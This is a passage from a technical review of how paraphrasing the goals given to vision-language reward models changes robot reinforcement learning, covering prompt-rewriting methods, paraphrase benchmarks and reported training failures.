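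The reward compares the goal with other goals, so if a shared template changed all the similarities by the same amount, the change would cancel out. Wording would matter only if it made the apps easier or harder to tell apart. The episode also ended as soon as the model gave a reward, so a template that triggered the reward too early would have ended the attempt before the agent had opened the app.

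Other early experiments made more obvious changes to the content of the prompt. In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (2024), the reward came from a diffusion model, a type of model that generates images from text. When "hands above head" or "hands on hips" was added to "a person standing", the simulated humanoid learned visibly different poses. In *FuRL* (2024), a simulated robot arm received a small language-based reward on top of the task's own reward for success. The arm learned faster with "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" than with "Open a drawer", and usually did poorly with the dummy text "None".

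Irrelevant text doesn't always harm performance, though. Adeniji and colleagues, who used language rewards only in an earlier training phase, compared six styles of prompt, including relevant verbs with synonyms for the object and snippets of Shakespeare. Agents trained with Shakespeare did about as well as those trained with relevant prompts when there was no added exploration bonus, but much worse when there was one. Adeniji and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the style of prompt. But if Shakespeare works as well as a relevant instruction, the meaning of the text probably contributed little, so the result is weak evidence about how the method handles paraphrases.

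### Rewriting the instruction automatically

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) is the most thorough study of how an instruction affects training. Its method, Demo2Reward, uses one vision-language model to rewrite the instruction for another, which then supplies the reward. The reward model, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives the instruction and five frames from an episode, and outputs 1 if the robot has completed the task and 0 if it hasn't.

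The search for a better instruction happens before the agent starts training and needs 3 to 10 demonstrations of the task, each labelled with the point at which the task is complete. A program cuts each demonstration into clips. Every clip starts at the beginning, and each ends one step later than the one before, so a demonstration of 100 steps yields 100 clips, most of which show the task unfinished.

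In each round, the rewriting model receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the reward model misjudged. It writes a new instruction, and the reward model judges all the clips again. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves this score:

score = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that get no reward, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that get one. TPR has such a small weight that lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point counts as much as raising TPR from 0% to 100%.

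This weighting can leave the search stuck on an instruction that never gives a reward. If the model always answers 0, the instruction has a TNR of 1 and a TPR of 0, so it scores 1.00 but teaches the agent nothing. An instruction that rewards every finished clip and only 2% of the unfinished ones would be far more useful, but it scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. An instruction can replace the one that never gives a reward only if its false-positive rate is less than a hundredth of its true-positive rate, and Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered. They therefore ran it ten times per task, for 100 rounds each, with two sizes of rewriting model, and kept the best result.

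Other prompts have produced the same failure by accident. In *Reward-Zero*, one prompt for a captioning model included the fallback phrase "No actions completed". The model gave that answer for every frame, and the method recognised progress in none of 18 cases.

Gumbsch and colleagues report error rates for four simulated tasks. PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square come from RoboMimic, a benchmark with human demonstrations. Assemble-Nut and Stick-Pull come from MetaWorld, a set of tabletop tasks with scripted demonstrations.

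| Task | Finished clips rewarded, before → after | Unfinished clips rewarded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

The original Stick-Pull instruction, "Grasp a stick and pull a box with the stick", never produced a reward on these clips. The original Assemble-Nut instruction rewarded unfinished clips more often than finished ones.

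A simpler way to reduce false positives is to require a higher probability of "yes" before counting an attempt as successful. *VLAW* (2026) describes a reward model that answered "yes" too readily. Requiring a probability above 0.8 substantially cut the false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts, with no change of wording. A stricter threshold might also have produced the changes on PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square, where the true-positive and false-positive rates both fell. It can't explain the result on Assemble-Nut, where the new instruction raised one rate and lowered the other. Changing a threshold moves both rates in the same direction, so the instruction must have changed how the model ranked the clips.

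The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the program chose each instruction from about 1,000 candidates using the same clips that produced these rates. For the simulated tasks, those clips came from only three demonstrations. All the demonstrations also end in success, so the unfinished clips show the early parts of good attempts, not mistakes. In PickPlace-Can, the original instruction was to put the can into "its corresponding container", one of four. Under the new one, any "compartment of the container" counts. No demonstration shows a can in the wrong place, so nothing in the clips favoured keeping that requirement.

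### Why false positives do more damage than misses

A short calculation shows why the error rates alone don't explain the benefit of rewriting. Suppose that the agent succeeds with probability p and gets one reward at the end of each episode. If the model's errors were random, the expected reward would be

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

where FPR is the false-positive rate. The factor TPR − FPR is how much the agent gains by succeeding instead of failing. For PickPlace-Can it is 1 − 0.261 = 0.739 with the original instruction and 0.688 with the new one. By this measure, the original instruction should be slightly better.

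With the original instruction, the model made a systematic error: it often gave a reward as soon as the robot had picked up the can. An agent can learn to end every episode in that position and collect almost the full reward, so it has little reason to place the can. With the new instruction, holding up the can earns nothing on the demonstration clips, while placing it earns a reward about 69% of the time. Random misses like these only scale the reward down. They don't change the best policy, although they may slow learning.

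One way wording can affect behaviour is by causing the reward model to score an unfinished state as success. The agent finds that state by trial and error, and training then makes the agent return to it. The false-positive rate on demonstrations can greatly understate this danger, because the agent will visit a wrongly rewarded state far more often than a demonstrator does.

Gumbsch and colleagues show this on Assemble-Nut with the instruction "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg". To make the effect easier to see, they had the model give a reward at every step instead of only at the end. Over five seeds, the agents collected more and more reward but never completed the task, even though the model had rewarded only 5.3% of the unfinished demonstration clips. Besides these false positives, the model also missed nearly every success.

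Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the two kinds of error more directly by building one artificial reward model that gave false positives and another that gave false negatives. The agents' final scores fell further with the false positives. They also found that agents with rewards from vision-language models often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to repeat the easiest action that earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of the harder, well-timed actions the instruction required.

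Their theoretical argument treats the language reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect. An overestimate, unlike an underestimate, raises the upper bound on how far the agent may fall short of the best policy. A higher bound doesn't prove that the agent will do worse, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

Huang and colleagues trace many false positives to the way cosine similarity handles instructions. Reversed recordings and negated instructions still scored highly, although the behaviour no longer matched the text. Cosine similarity also tends to reward half-finished sequences, so an agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" might get a reward for just picking up the tool. An instruction that names an easy first step may therefore be riskier than one that describes only the final state. That would be a second reason to avoid action verbs, besides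 the one Baumli and colleagues suggest.

### What the agents learned

Gumbsch and colleagues tested the rewritten instructions by training agents with both the original and new versions, keeping the reward model, learning algorithm and demonstrations the same. The reward came only at the end of an episode. They turned off early termination because ending an episode at the moment of success would have signalled success to the agent.

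| Setting | Seeds | Result with the rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic, two tasks | 5 | Higher success than with the original on both |
| MetaWorld, four tasks | 10 | Up to 40% higher success; close to true rewards on Coffee-Push |
| MetaWorld, two tasks, second learning algorithm | 5 | As good as the original or better |
| Real robot arm, putting a lid on a pot | 3 | About 20% higher success after 100 episodes; on par with true rewards |

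The MetaWorld tasks are hard in this set-up, and even agents trained on the true reward peaked at 60–80% success. With most of the other reward models in the comparison, including RoboReward, the agents learned little or nothing. The real-robot result comes from one task and three runs, so its 20% advantage is uncertain, but it is in the same direction as the simulation results.

In a separate test on two MetaWorld tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues showed the reward model a successful video alongside the original instruction. The agents did worse than with the instruction alone, and worse than when the demonstrations were turned into text. Access to a demonstration therefore does not explain the benefit by itself.

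NutAssembly-Square is the most surprising success, since the model rewarded only one in 15 finished clips under the new instruction. That instruction requires the gripper to have let go of the nut, and many of the finished clips may stop before that. An agent that places the nut early has the rest of the episode to let go before the model judges it, which is a likely reason for the success. The true-positive rate on clips may therefore understate how often the agent's own successes earned a reward.

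Gumbsch and colleagues also repeated the search to get three instructions each for Box-Close and Coffee-Push, and trained agents on each instruction with five seeds. Success rates varied somewhat during training but ended at similar levels. They conclude that the method can find several workable instructions. Because the search had selected all of these instructions for agreeing with the same labels, the result doesn't show that agents are insensitive to wording. Success might have varied much more across three randomly chosen phrasings.

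### What the rewritten instructions add

The three Box-Close instructions aren't paraphrases of one another. The task is to "grasp the cover and close the box with it", and the instructions define success in different ways:

| Instruction | What the final frame must show |
|---|---|
| Main | The gripper holds the cover, and the cover overlaps the top of the box |
| Second | The box is fully closed and clear of the table |
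| Third | The gripper has lifted the box, and a green dot is visible on its top face |

A person could follow the third instruction without closing the box, yet agents trained with each of the three instructions had similar success at closing it. This is presumably because the model's answers under each instruction happened to match the labels well enough, despite the differences in meaning.

The Stick-Pull instruction is a clearer case of wording that works despite being inaccurate. The stick is blue, but the new instruction tells the model to check that "the red stick" is in the gripper. Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to visual artefacts from the way the gripper lines up with the stick. They argue that such descriptions can produce more reliable rewards because they match how the model perceives the scene. If so, correcting "red" to "blue" could make the reward worse.

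However, they did not test that correction. The instruction also requires the stick to touch the box and the box to be next to a green ball, and these conditions alone may explain the result. Changing the one word and scoring the same clips again would show in minutes whether the correction matters.

The lid task may be another example. The robot holds the lid and has to move it onto the pot, and the ground-truth check uses only the position of the robot's hand. But the new instruction counts the task as incomplete if the gripper is still touching the lid. If the gripper stays closed throughout, no attempt can meet this condition, and since the agents learned the task anyway, the model can't have applied it literally.

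These experiments show that the text of an instruction can change what an agent learns, since only the text differed between runs. They don't show what happens when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. The original Stick-Pull instruction doesn't specify where the box should go, while the new one specifies that it should end up beside the green ball. Gumbsch and colleagues' method extracts such details from labelled demonstrations, so much of the improvement may come from a fuller definition of the task. The new instructions are also several times longer, list conditions for failure and specify what the model should ignore. Training runs with a detailed instruction written by a person, and with several rewordings of it, would help separate the effect of content from that of phrasing.

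Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method may also fit an instruction too closely to the demonstrations if the camera or lighting changes before training. They suggest using several viewpoints or keeping the new text close to the original. A description based on a visual artefact, such as the "red" stick, seems especially likely to fail after such a change.

### The missing test with strict paraphrases

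Outside CartPole, no training runs from 2025 or 2026 appear to have used vision-language rewards that differed only by a strict paraphrase of the goal. Three experiments come close, but each departs from that design in an important way.

The most striking result involves text instead of images. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages from the dungeon game NetHack, trained a reward model on its preferences, and added that reward to the game's own. In one task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon. With the default prompt, the agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another creature looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success. With a reworded prompt of very similar meaning, it learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle.

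On another task, where the agent had to maximize its score, the same rewording made no significant difference. So the effect of wording depended on whether the task had a loophole that one version of the reward helped the agent find. The two prompts aren't strict paraphrases, because the reworded one adds instructions for Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message more likely to show improvement. Klissarov and colleagues tried only one rewording, so they can't say how often rewording changes the agent's behaviour.

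*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) includes a training run with a much closer paraphrase. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. A vision-language model scores short clips on whether they show success, and the agent learns more often from clips with high scores. The reward comes from the environment, so the wording affects which clips the agent learns from most often but not what it is rewarded for.

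All three runs with the original question reached 100% success. The five runs with the paraphrase averaged 84%, with a standard error of 16 points, which is consistent with four runs at 100% and one at about 20%. This is hardly evidence that the wording had an effect, because if one of the eight runs was going to fail whatever the wording, there was a five in eight chance that it would be one with the paraphrase.

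The same researchers scored 2,000 recorded clips with five versions of the question. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, two full paraphrases gave the same label as the original on 91% and 95% of clips. A shorter version, "Is a task goal or subgoal visibly achieved in this clip?", left out the instruction to answer "No" when no success was visible, and it labelled every clip a success. Its raw scores still separated successful clips from the rest almost as well as the original's. The shorter wording had mainly raised all the scores, which pushed them over the threshold.

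Using those labels as rewards would therefore have given the agent a constant signal, whereas the raw scores would have kept most of the information. Demo2Reward and other methods that ask for a 1 or a 0 build a threshold into the answer, so a small change in wording can reverse many rewards at once.

In many systems the robot's policy also receives an instruction, and strict paraphrases of that instruction have had large effects on the policy. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested policies on LIBERO-Goal, a benchmark where only the instruction tells the robot which task to do. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered one policy's success rate by 36.8 percentage points. After further training that included paraphrases, the drop was 4.0 points. A control policy with the same extra training but no paraphrases still dropped by 43.6 points. The policy trained on paraphrases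 still failed every time it received the wrong instruction, so it had not become robust by ignoring the text.

A test of reward wording has to change the sentence given to the reward model while keeping the policy's prompt fixed. If both receive the same reworded sentence, a drop in success could come from either. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) instead varies the policy's prompt, for instance from "open the drawer" to "pull the handle toward you", while the reward depends only on whether the drawer opens, so it does not test the effect of reward wording.

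The missing experiment would paraphrase only the text given to the reward model and keep the policy's text fixed. Gumbsch and colleagues' MetaWorld set-up would suit it, since one training run takes about an hour and a half on one graphics card. Testing six paraphrases and an instruction for the wrong task, with ten seeds each, would take about 105 hours.

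## Paraphrase benchmarks on robot recordings

A reward model can also score recorded videos of robots. Testing paraphrases this way takes much less compute than testing them in training runs, because the behaviour stays the same and only the sentence given to the model changes. If the same video gets two different scores, the cause is either the wording or randomness in the model.

### ROBORMBENCH

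Jeung and colleagues built the most direct test of this kind, ROBORMBENCH. It has 2,390 recordings of real robots with ground-truth progress labels, and 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine per recording. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve existing benchmarks for robot reward models, and ROBORMBENCH is the only one that targets paraphrase invariance.

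The paraphrases are of three kinds, shown here with invented rewrites of "put the cup on the shelf":

| Kind of rewrite | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The words | "place the mug on the shelf" |
| Syntactic | The structure of the sentence | "the shelf is where the cup should go" |
| Action-goal | Presumably whether the sentence names the action or its result | "the cup is on the shelf" |

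General-purpose VLMs, both proprietary and open, often broke paraphrase invariance: rewording the instruction could change the progress score substantially, and sometimes changed the model's judgement from failure to success or the reverse. Scores became less stable as the rewrites moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help, but dedicated reward models, trained with labels tied to robot recordings, were substantially more stable.

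Rewording a goal can change whether a model judges the task complete. Suppose a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf is labelled complete. The model gives it a progress score of 0.82 under the command "put the cup on the shelf" and 0.46 under the description "the cup is on the shelf". If any score above 0.5 counts as success, the model is correct under the command and wrong under the description. Without the label, a researcher would know only that the two scores disagree, and would miss cases where both wordings give the same wrong score.

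The share of videos with a flipped verdict depends on how many paraphrases each video gets. If each of nine paraphrases independently had a 5% chance of flipping the verdict, 37% of videos would have at least one flipped verdict. Someone who trains a robot with one sentence runs the 5% risk, so the rate per paraphrase is more useful to them.

A fair test also needs repeated runs with identical wording. Liang and colleagues found that swapping the main camera changed a model's judgement more often than rerunning the same input did, which implies that reruns changed it too. Only variation beyond what reruns produce is an effect of wording.

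Instability grows as the rewrites diverge more from the original wording. This may be because models handle unfamiliar phrasing less well, or because the more distant rewrites are less exact paraphrases. For example, if the cup is already on the shelf when the video starts and the robot never touches it, "the cup is on the shelf" is true but "the robot put the cup on the shelf" is false. Two sentences can therefore be equivalent for most recordings but deserve different scores for a few, and a check for equal meaning has to take the video into account to catch this.

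Reasoning doesn't reliably help. A model that reasons first may work out from the sentence what success looks like, and different sentences can lead it to different requirements. The deeper cause may be that these models often fail to track how actions change the state, as *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark built on simple grid worlds, suggests. If so, wording should matter most on videos whose outcome the model can't reliably judge, and ROBORMBENCH's progress labels could help test this.

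### Ten wordings per task

*D&A* includes a smaller set of reworded instructions. Its benchmark has 54 recordings of a two-armed robot, half of them failures, and covers 14 tasks with ten instructions each. A person wrote one instruction per task, and Gemini 3 Flash generated the other nine from that instruction and the first frame of a recording.

The prompt specified paraphrases that kept the meaning but varied in phrasing, vocabulary and specificity. Varying the specificity can change what counts as success. One task is to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee beans, and in one recording the robot stops at 14.8 grams. That is a failure under the original instruction, but it might reasonably count as a success under a paraphrase that dropped "exactly".

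The benchmark measures how well a model's final scores rank good attempts above bad ones, on a scale from -1 to 1:

| Method | Rank agreement |
|---|---|
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 |
| Robometer | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a plain prompt | 0.44 |
| RoboReward | 0.43 |
| TOPReward | 0.24 |

These figures combine all the wordings, so they don't measure paraphrase invariance. A result of 0.67 could mean that every wording scored 0.67, or that half scored 0.90 and the other half 0.44. The recordings are public, so a researcher could calculate the spread across wordings without collecting new robot data.

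The D&A method could be either more or less sensitive to wording. One model call lists objects based on the instruction and the video. A later call, which describes the video, is given this list but not the instruction, so the wording can affect the description only through the list. Another call then writes a definition of success and scores the description against it. If two paraphrases lead to the same object list and definition, they should get similar scores.

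But the scoring prompt is strict about nouns. The task's wording determines which objects count, and the model may not rename objects in the scene to match it. If all the required objects are missing, every score must be zero. If the description mentions a cup and the instruction asks for a mug, a literal reading of these rules would give a perfect attempt no credit, though the object list may prevent this by supplying the instruction's own noun. Relaxing the rules to allow synonyms would weaken their protection against rewarding the wrong object.

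In another test from *D&A*, GPT-5.3 had to score a video of a robot folding a shirt against the instruction "unfold the shirt". It wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next. The program ignored the instruction, so rewording it could not have changed the score.

### What relabelling teaches

Dedicated reward models need examples of failure, but most large collections of robot data consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues' RoboReward creates examples of failure by relabelling successful videos. For example, a video of a robot putting an apple in a bowl might start with the instruction "put the apple in the bowl" and a score of 5 out of 5. Relabelling keeps the video but changes the instruction to something the robot did not do, such as "put the apple on the plate", and lowers the score. Lee and colleagues also cut some successful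 videos short, so that the same instruction is paired with an unfinished attempt.

Relabelling forces the model to use the text because the same frames appear with different instructions. Suppose each training video appears twice, once with its original instruction and a score of 5, and once with a wrong instruction and a score of 1. A model that ignored the text would give both copies the same score, so its average error would be at least 2 points, while a model that used the text could reduce the error to zero.

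The method teaches sensitivity to meaning but does not directly teach paraphrase invariance. The example doesn't show that "place the apple in the bowl" also deserves a 5, so the model has to learn that from its earlier language training or from the variety of instructions in the robot data. Relabelling could even work against invariance if the wrong instructions had a recognisable style. If people typed the true instructions and a language model generated the wrong ones, a reward model could learn to give low scores to machine-written phrasing, which many paraphrases would share. Liang and colleagues raise a similar concern about artificially generated robot failures, where a model can learn the artefacts instead of the failure.

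The kind of wrong instruction used in training also matters. Changing the instruction to a different task teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but Liang and colleagues point out that this helps less when the instruction stays the same and the robot puts the object in the wrong place. This fits the earlier drawer results, in which RoboReward and Robometer were barely sensitive to which drawer the instruction named.

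This makes Jeung and colleagues' finding about dedicated reward models harder to interpret. Better knowledge of robot tasks could make a model more stable, but so could a coarse scale or a weak response to the text. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and VLMs on 1,117 videos of real robots and found signs of both problems. RoboReward's score stayed the same across about three quarters of the one-second steps in which the task's state changed, because its five grades are too coarse to reflect most changes. They could also hide a small effect of wording. RoboReward's final scores were still useful for identifying successful attempts.

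The same study also compared full instructions with narrower ones. If a robot has finished with one of two objects, for example, a reward model should give more credit under an instruction that mentions only that object than under one that mentions both. General-purpose VLMs given the whole video did so in most pairs, but the dedicated models Robo-Dopamine, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 did so in fewer than half. A model that misses such a large change in the task may also look stable under paraphrase only because it responds too little to the instruction.

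Dedicated models differ widely. *FLORA* (2026) presents one that recognised 53.3% of the steps in which a robot was failing, while no other model in the comparison exceeded 11.7%. That model also mislabelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. A stability score for dedicated models as a group could hide such differences.

Specialised training may also help less on new robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 robot episodes to judge whether an attempt had succeeded. On a type of robot that appeared in the training data, the model was right 95.2% of the time, averaged over successes and failures, compared with 88.1% for the model it started from. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it scored 78.2% and the starting model 79.4%. If stability under paraphrase behaves like accuracy, it could also decline on recordings unlike the training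 data.

RoboJev's training data included images with altered colour and compression, and videos with mismatched instructions. None of the listed alterations rewords an instruction while keeping its meaning. Chen did not test reworded instructions, but cites ROBORMBENCH and describes sensitivity to phrasing as a known failure mode of vision-language reward models.

Liang and colleagues describe Rewarding DINO, a 2026 reward model from Krack and colleagues, as a small network on top of frozen image and text features that learns to rank states in the same order as hand-written reward formulas. They mention no test with reworded instructions. Learning to rank states correctly under one instruction does not guarantee that the model will give a state the same score when the instruction is paraphrased.

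### Training for equal scores

Researchers have directly trained text reward models, which score chatbots' answers, to be less sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites the inputs to these models in ways that should preserve the meaning or the ranking of the answers. Models that did very well on the standard benchmark lost a lot of accuracy on the rewritten inputs, and some did worse than random guessing. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one group of difficult chat questions and also made them more robust to other kinds of rewriting.

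For a robot reward model, the same idea adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = (R(v, l) − y)² + λ(R(v, l) − R(v, l′))²

Here v is the video, l the instruction, l′ a paraphrase and y the correct score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives 4.8 for the original and 3.9 for the paraphrase, the penalty is 0.81λ.

When the correct score is known, it is simpler to train on the paraphrase with the same label. The penalty also works on unlabelled videos, since it only compares the model's two scores. But a model that gives every video a 3 has a penalty of zero, so training also needs labelled examples with different scores. Relabelled videos would be a natural addition, because they penalise a model for ignoring a real change of meaning. Paraphrase training made CLIP's text encoder only slightly more consistent, so it is hard to predict how much it would help robot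 rewards. Demo2Reward avoids the problem by searching for one wording that works with a particular model.

*LIBERO-Para* tests robot policies rather than reward models. It paraphrases the instructions given to a simulated robot, varying the description of the action and the name of the object separately. The success rates of seven policies fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points, with especially sharp drops when the wording for the object changed. As with reward models, larger policies were not reliably more robust, and one with 7.5 billion parameters was about as robust as one with 0.9 billion. Training on data with four times the task diversity left the drop almost unchanged, at 32.4 points instead of 33.2.

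*LIBERO-Para* also uses a metric, PRIDE, that accounts for how hard each paraphrase is. One policy, π0.5, succeeded 71.4% of the time but had a PRIDE score of 65.4, because it succeeded more often on the easier paraphrases. A similar weighting would suit reward benchmarks, where an average over many minor rewrites could hide poor performance on rewrites that differ more from the original wording.

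Robustness to paraphrases doesn't always require paraphrases in the training data. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) improved three policies' success on reworded instructions using only demonstrations with the original wording. One of its tests gives a policy three versions of each instruction, for example:

- the original, "open the middle drawer of the cabinet"
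- a paraphrase, "slide open the cabinet's center drawer"
- an instruction for another task, "put the bowl on the stove"

A reward benchmark could score every recording under such a set. Replacing the stove instruction with "open the top drawer of the cabinet" would make the test much harder, judging by Robometer's results.

### From recorded scores to trained behaviour

Fixed recordings can't show whether a policy trained on an unstable reward would behave differently. Luo and colleagues tested Robometer both on recordings and as a reward for training. On recordings of an untrained policy's attempts, it separated successes from failures well, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Training the policy on Robometer's reward raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage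 points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own signal for task completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. At the ideal optimum, the probability of an attempt τ is

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) exp(R(τ)/β)

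where β sets the strength of that penalty. Attempts become more common if they score well compared with the attempts they can replace. Wrong-drawer failures grew because most of the policy's other attempts were failures with much lower scores.

The same formula shows why a benchmark's instability score can be a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose that the robot can replace any kind of attempt with any other, and that β is 0.5. All the numbers are invented:

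| Quantity | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts before training | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| Score with the original wording | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score with a uniformly lower paraphrase | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Score with a more discriminating paraphrase | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share after training on the original | 36% | 22% | 43% |
| Share after training on the uniformly lower paraphrase | 36% | 22% | 43% |
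| Share after training on the more discriminating paraphrase | 40% | 11% | 48% |

The paraphrase that lowers every score by 0.2 changes the pass/fail verdict on 35% of the recordings when the pass mark is 0.55, but training with it produces the same policy as training with the original wording. The more discriminating paraphrase changes the average score by only 0.06 and the verdict on 15% of the recordings, yet training with it halves the share of wrong-object failures.

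Recordings may therefore be more informative if a researcher collects them from the starting policy's attempts, scores them under each paraphrase, and compares the average scores for successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. Luo and colleagues ran a version of this check before training, and it correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies. The check depends on the starting policy producing the failures that matter, some of which may appear only during training.

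By contrast, scores on recordings are directly relevant to filtering data. Engineers use reward models to select good attempts from large collections, where different people may have described the same task in different words. Suppose that good and poor attempts score 0.80 and 0.50 under one person's wording, but 0.45 and 0.15 under another's. Good attempts score higher than poor ones under each wording, but no single cutoff works for both. A cutoff low enough to keep the second person's good attempts would also keep the first person's poor ones.

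## Reported failures and what caused them

In several published failures, either the reward model could not distinguish success from failure or the camera did not show the difference. Rewording the goal is the easiest change to make, but it would probably have done little in these cases.

### The robot that walked backwards

Rahman and Wachs trained an agent on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, with the goal "A robot walking upright steadily". It learned a stable, upright gait but walked backwards. They attribute this to the goal not specifying a direction, and walking backwards does fit the wording. Rocamonde and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a reward will be wrong if the text leaves out part of what the designer intends.

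The obvious remedy is to name a direction. Rahman and Wachs wrote a prompt that does, "A two-legged robot walking steadily to the right in an upright posture", but used it only to rank recorded episodes, where it scored about the same as the original. Their list of training goals for Walker2D contains only the prompt without a direction, so their results don't show whether the longer one would have turned the robot round.

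InfeRL may not be able to tell walking forwards from walking backwards. It computes its reward from the latest frame or a short clip, and a still image of someone in mid-stride looks much the same either way. A clip helps only if the model uses the order of the frames, and Huang and colleagues found that reversed recordings still scored highly under the original instruction. The simulator's default camera also follows the robot, which hides its progress along the ground.

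If the agent learned mainly to stay upright and prolong its episodes, the direction it moved in was an accident of training. Putting a flag at one end of the track and describing the robot as next to the flag might work better than adding "to the right", because a single frame would then show whether the robot had gone in the intended direction.

Rahman and Wachs also report an apparent success with movement, in which Ant, the four-legged robot, learned to spin in place when its goal described spinning. But a single frame can't show spinning or direction. If the reward came from video clips, the model may have responded to the motion. If it came from single frames, the agent may have earned its reward by staying centred and balanced, and the spinning may have been incidental. Training a second agent on a prompt about standing still would show whether the word "spinning" mattered.

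### Several goals in one sentence

Rahman and Wachs built two CartPole variants with pictures in the background. In CartPole-FireWater, a fire icon is on the left and a water droplet on the right. The goal describes a cart directly under the fire and far from the water, with its pole upright. CartPole-MultiCue adds umbrellas and clouds, and one of its goals puts the cart under the right-hand umbrella, away from the fire and out of the rain.

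In FireWater, the agents often moved towards the fire but sometimes lost their balance. In MultiCue, they frequently reached the right-hand umbrella, though some stopped under the left-hand one. Rahman and Wachs give no counts for these outcomes. They report that PPO solved the two variants in 300 and 360 episodes, but "solved" may refer only to balancing.

They suggest that the agents did better in MultiCue because CLIP recognises umbrellas and rain more easily than a stylised water droplet. Recognising the objects isn't enough, however, because the fire and the water are visible in every frame and only the cart's position relative to them changes. An encoder that mostly adds up the meanings of individual words would give nearly the same score everywhere on the track. The encoders in Delisle and Perona's tests also had the most difficulty with changes of position.

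The agents that chose the wrong umbrella had to distinguish "right" from "left". A much larger encoder failed to do this in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024). The researchers gradually moved a simulated humanoid from a pose with its right hand raised to one with its left hand raised, and scored each step against two sentences, one for each pose. The two scores rose and fell together, and the same happened with a video of a real person.

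The two sentences had a text similarity of 0.9978, and Cachet and colleagues conclude that any image must score almost the same on both. That is a little too strong, because embeddings this similar are still 0.066 apart, and an image's two scores could differ by up to that much. Such a difference is not negligible for their encoder, because fine-tuning the poses raised the average score by only 0.008 and still sometimes improved them visibly. The matching curves are better evidence of the problem than the text similarity.

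Even with a better encoder, a single score lets an agent trade one condition against another. Splitting the sentence into two prompts and adding their scores doesn't prevent this, because

g₁·s + g₂·s = (g₁ + g₂)·s

The sum acts like a single prompt whose vector is g₁ + g₂. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward would force the agent to attend to both conditions. Here are two frames with invented scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

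| Frame | Pole score | Position score | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright pole, cart far from the fire | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Slightly leaning pole, cart near the fire | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Rewarding the sum of the scores favours an agent that ignores the fire, while rewarding the lower score favours one that makes progress on both. Using the lower score works only if the position score measures position. A researcher could test this by swapping "fire" and "water" in the prompt and rescoring the same frames. Rahman and Wachs list no training run with the swapped prompt, so their agents may have drifted towards the fire for some other reason.

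### Poses that CLIP could not distinguish

Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid learned five of eight poses in 2023. Five of the eight prompts, including all three that failed, begin with the same words:

| Words after "a humanoid robot standing up" | Success rate |
|---|---|
| (none) | 100% |
| with both arms raised | 100% |
| with hands on hips | 64% |
| with its arms crossed | 0% |
| on one leg | 0% |

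The prompts are so similar that their form can hardly explain the results. Raised arms change the robot's outline a lot, whereas crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing. Rocamonde and colleagues think CLIP could not detect such small differences. Further work on the prompts brought no major gain, which is direct evidence that rewording was not enough.

The 64% figure describes a single agent, so another run might have done better or worse. For each pose, the researchers trained agents with four random seeds and kept the version with the highest CLIP reward. One researcher then watched 100 attempts and counted those in which the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

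They suggest a separate cause for the failure to stand on one leg. The simulated robot's round feet may make the pose very hard or even impossible to hold. If so, neither a better prompt nor a better model would help. Training an agent on a hand-written reward for lifting one foot would test this, because if that agent still fell over, CLIP could not be the cause. Cachet and colleagues gave their humanoid proper feet so that it could stand stably, and their 256 tasks include balancing on one leg, so their humanoid would allow a fairer test of the prompt.

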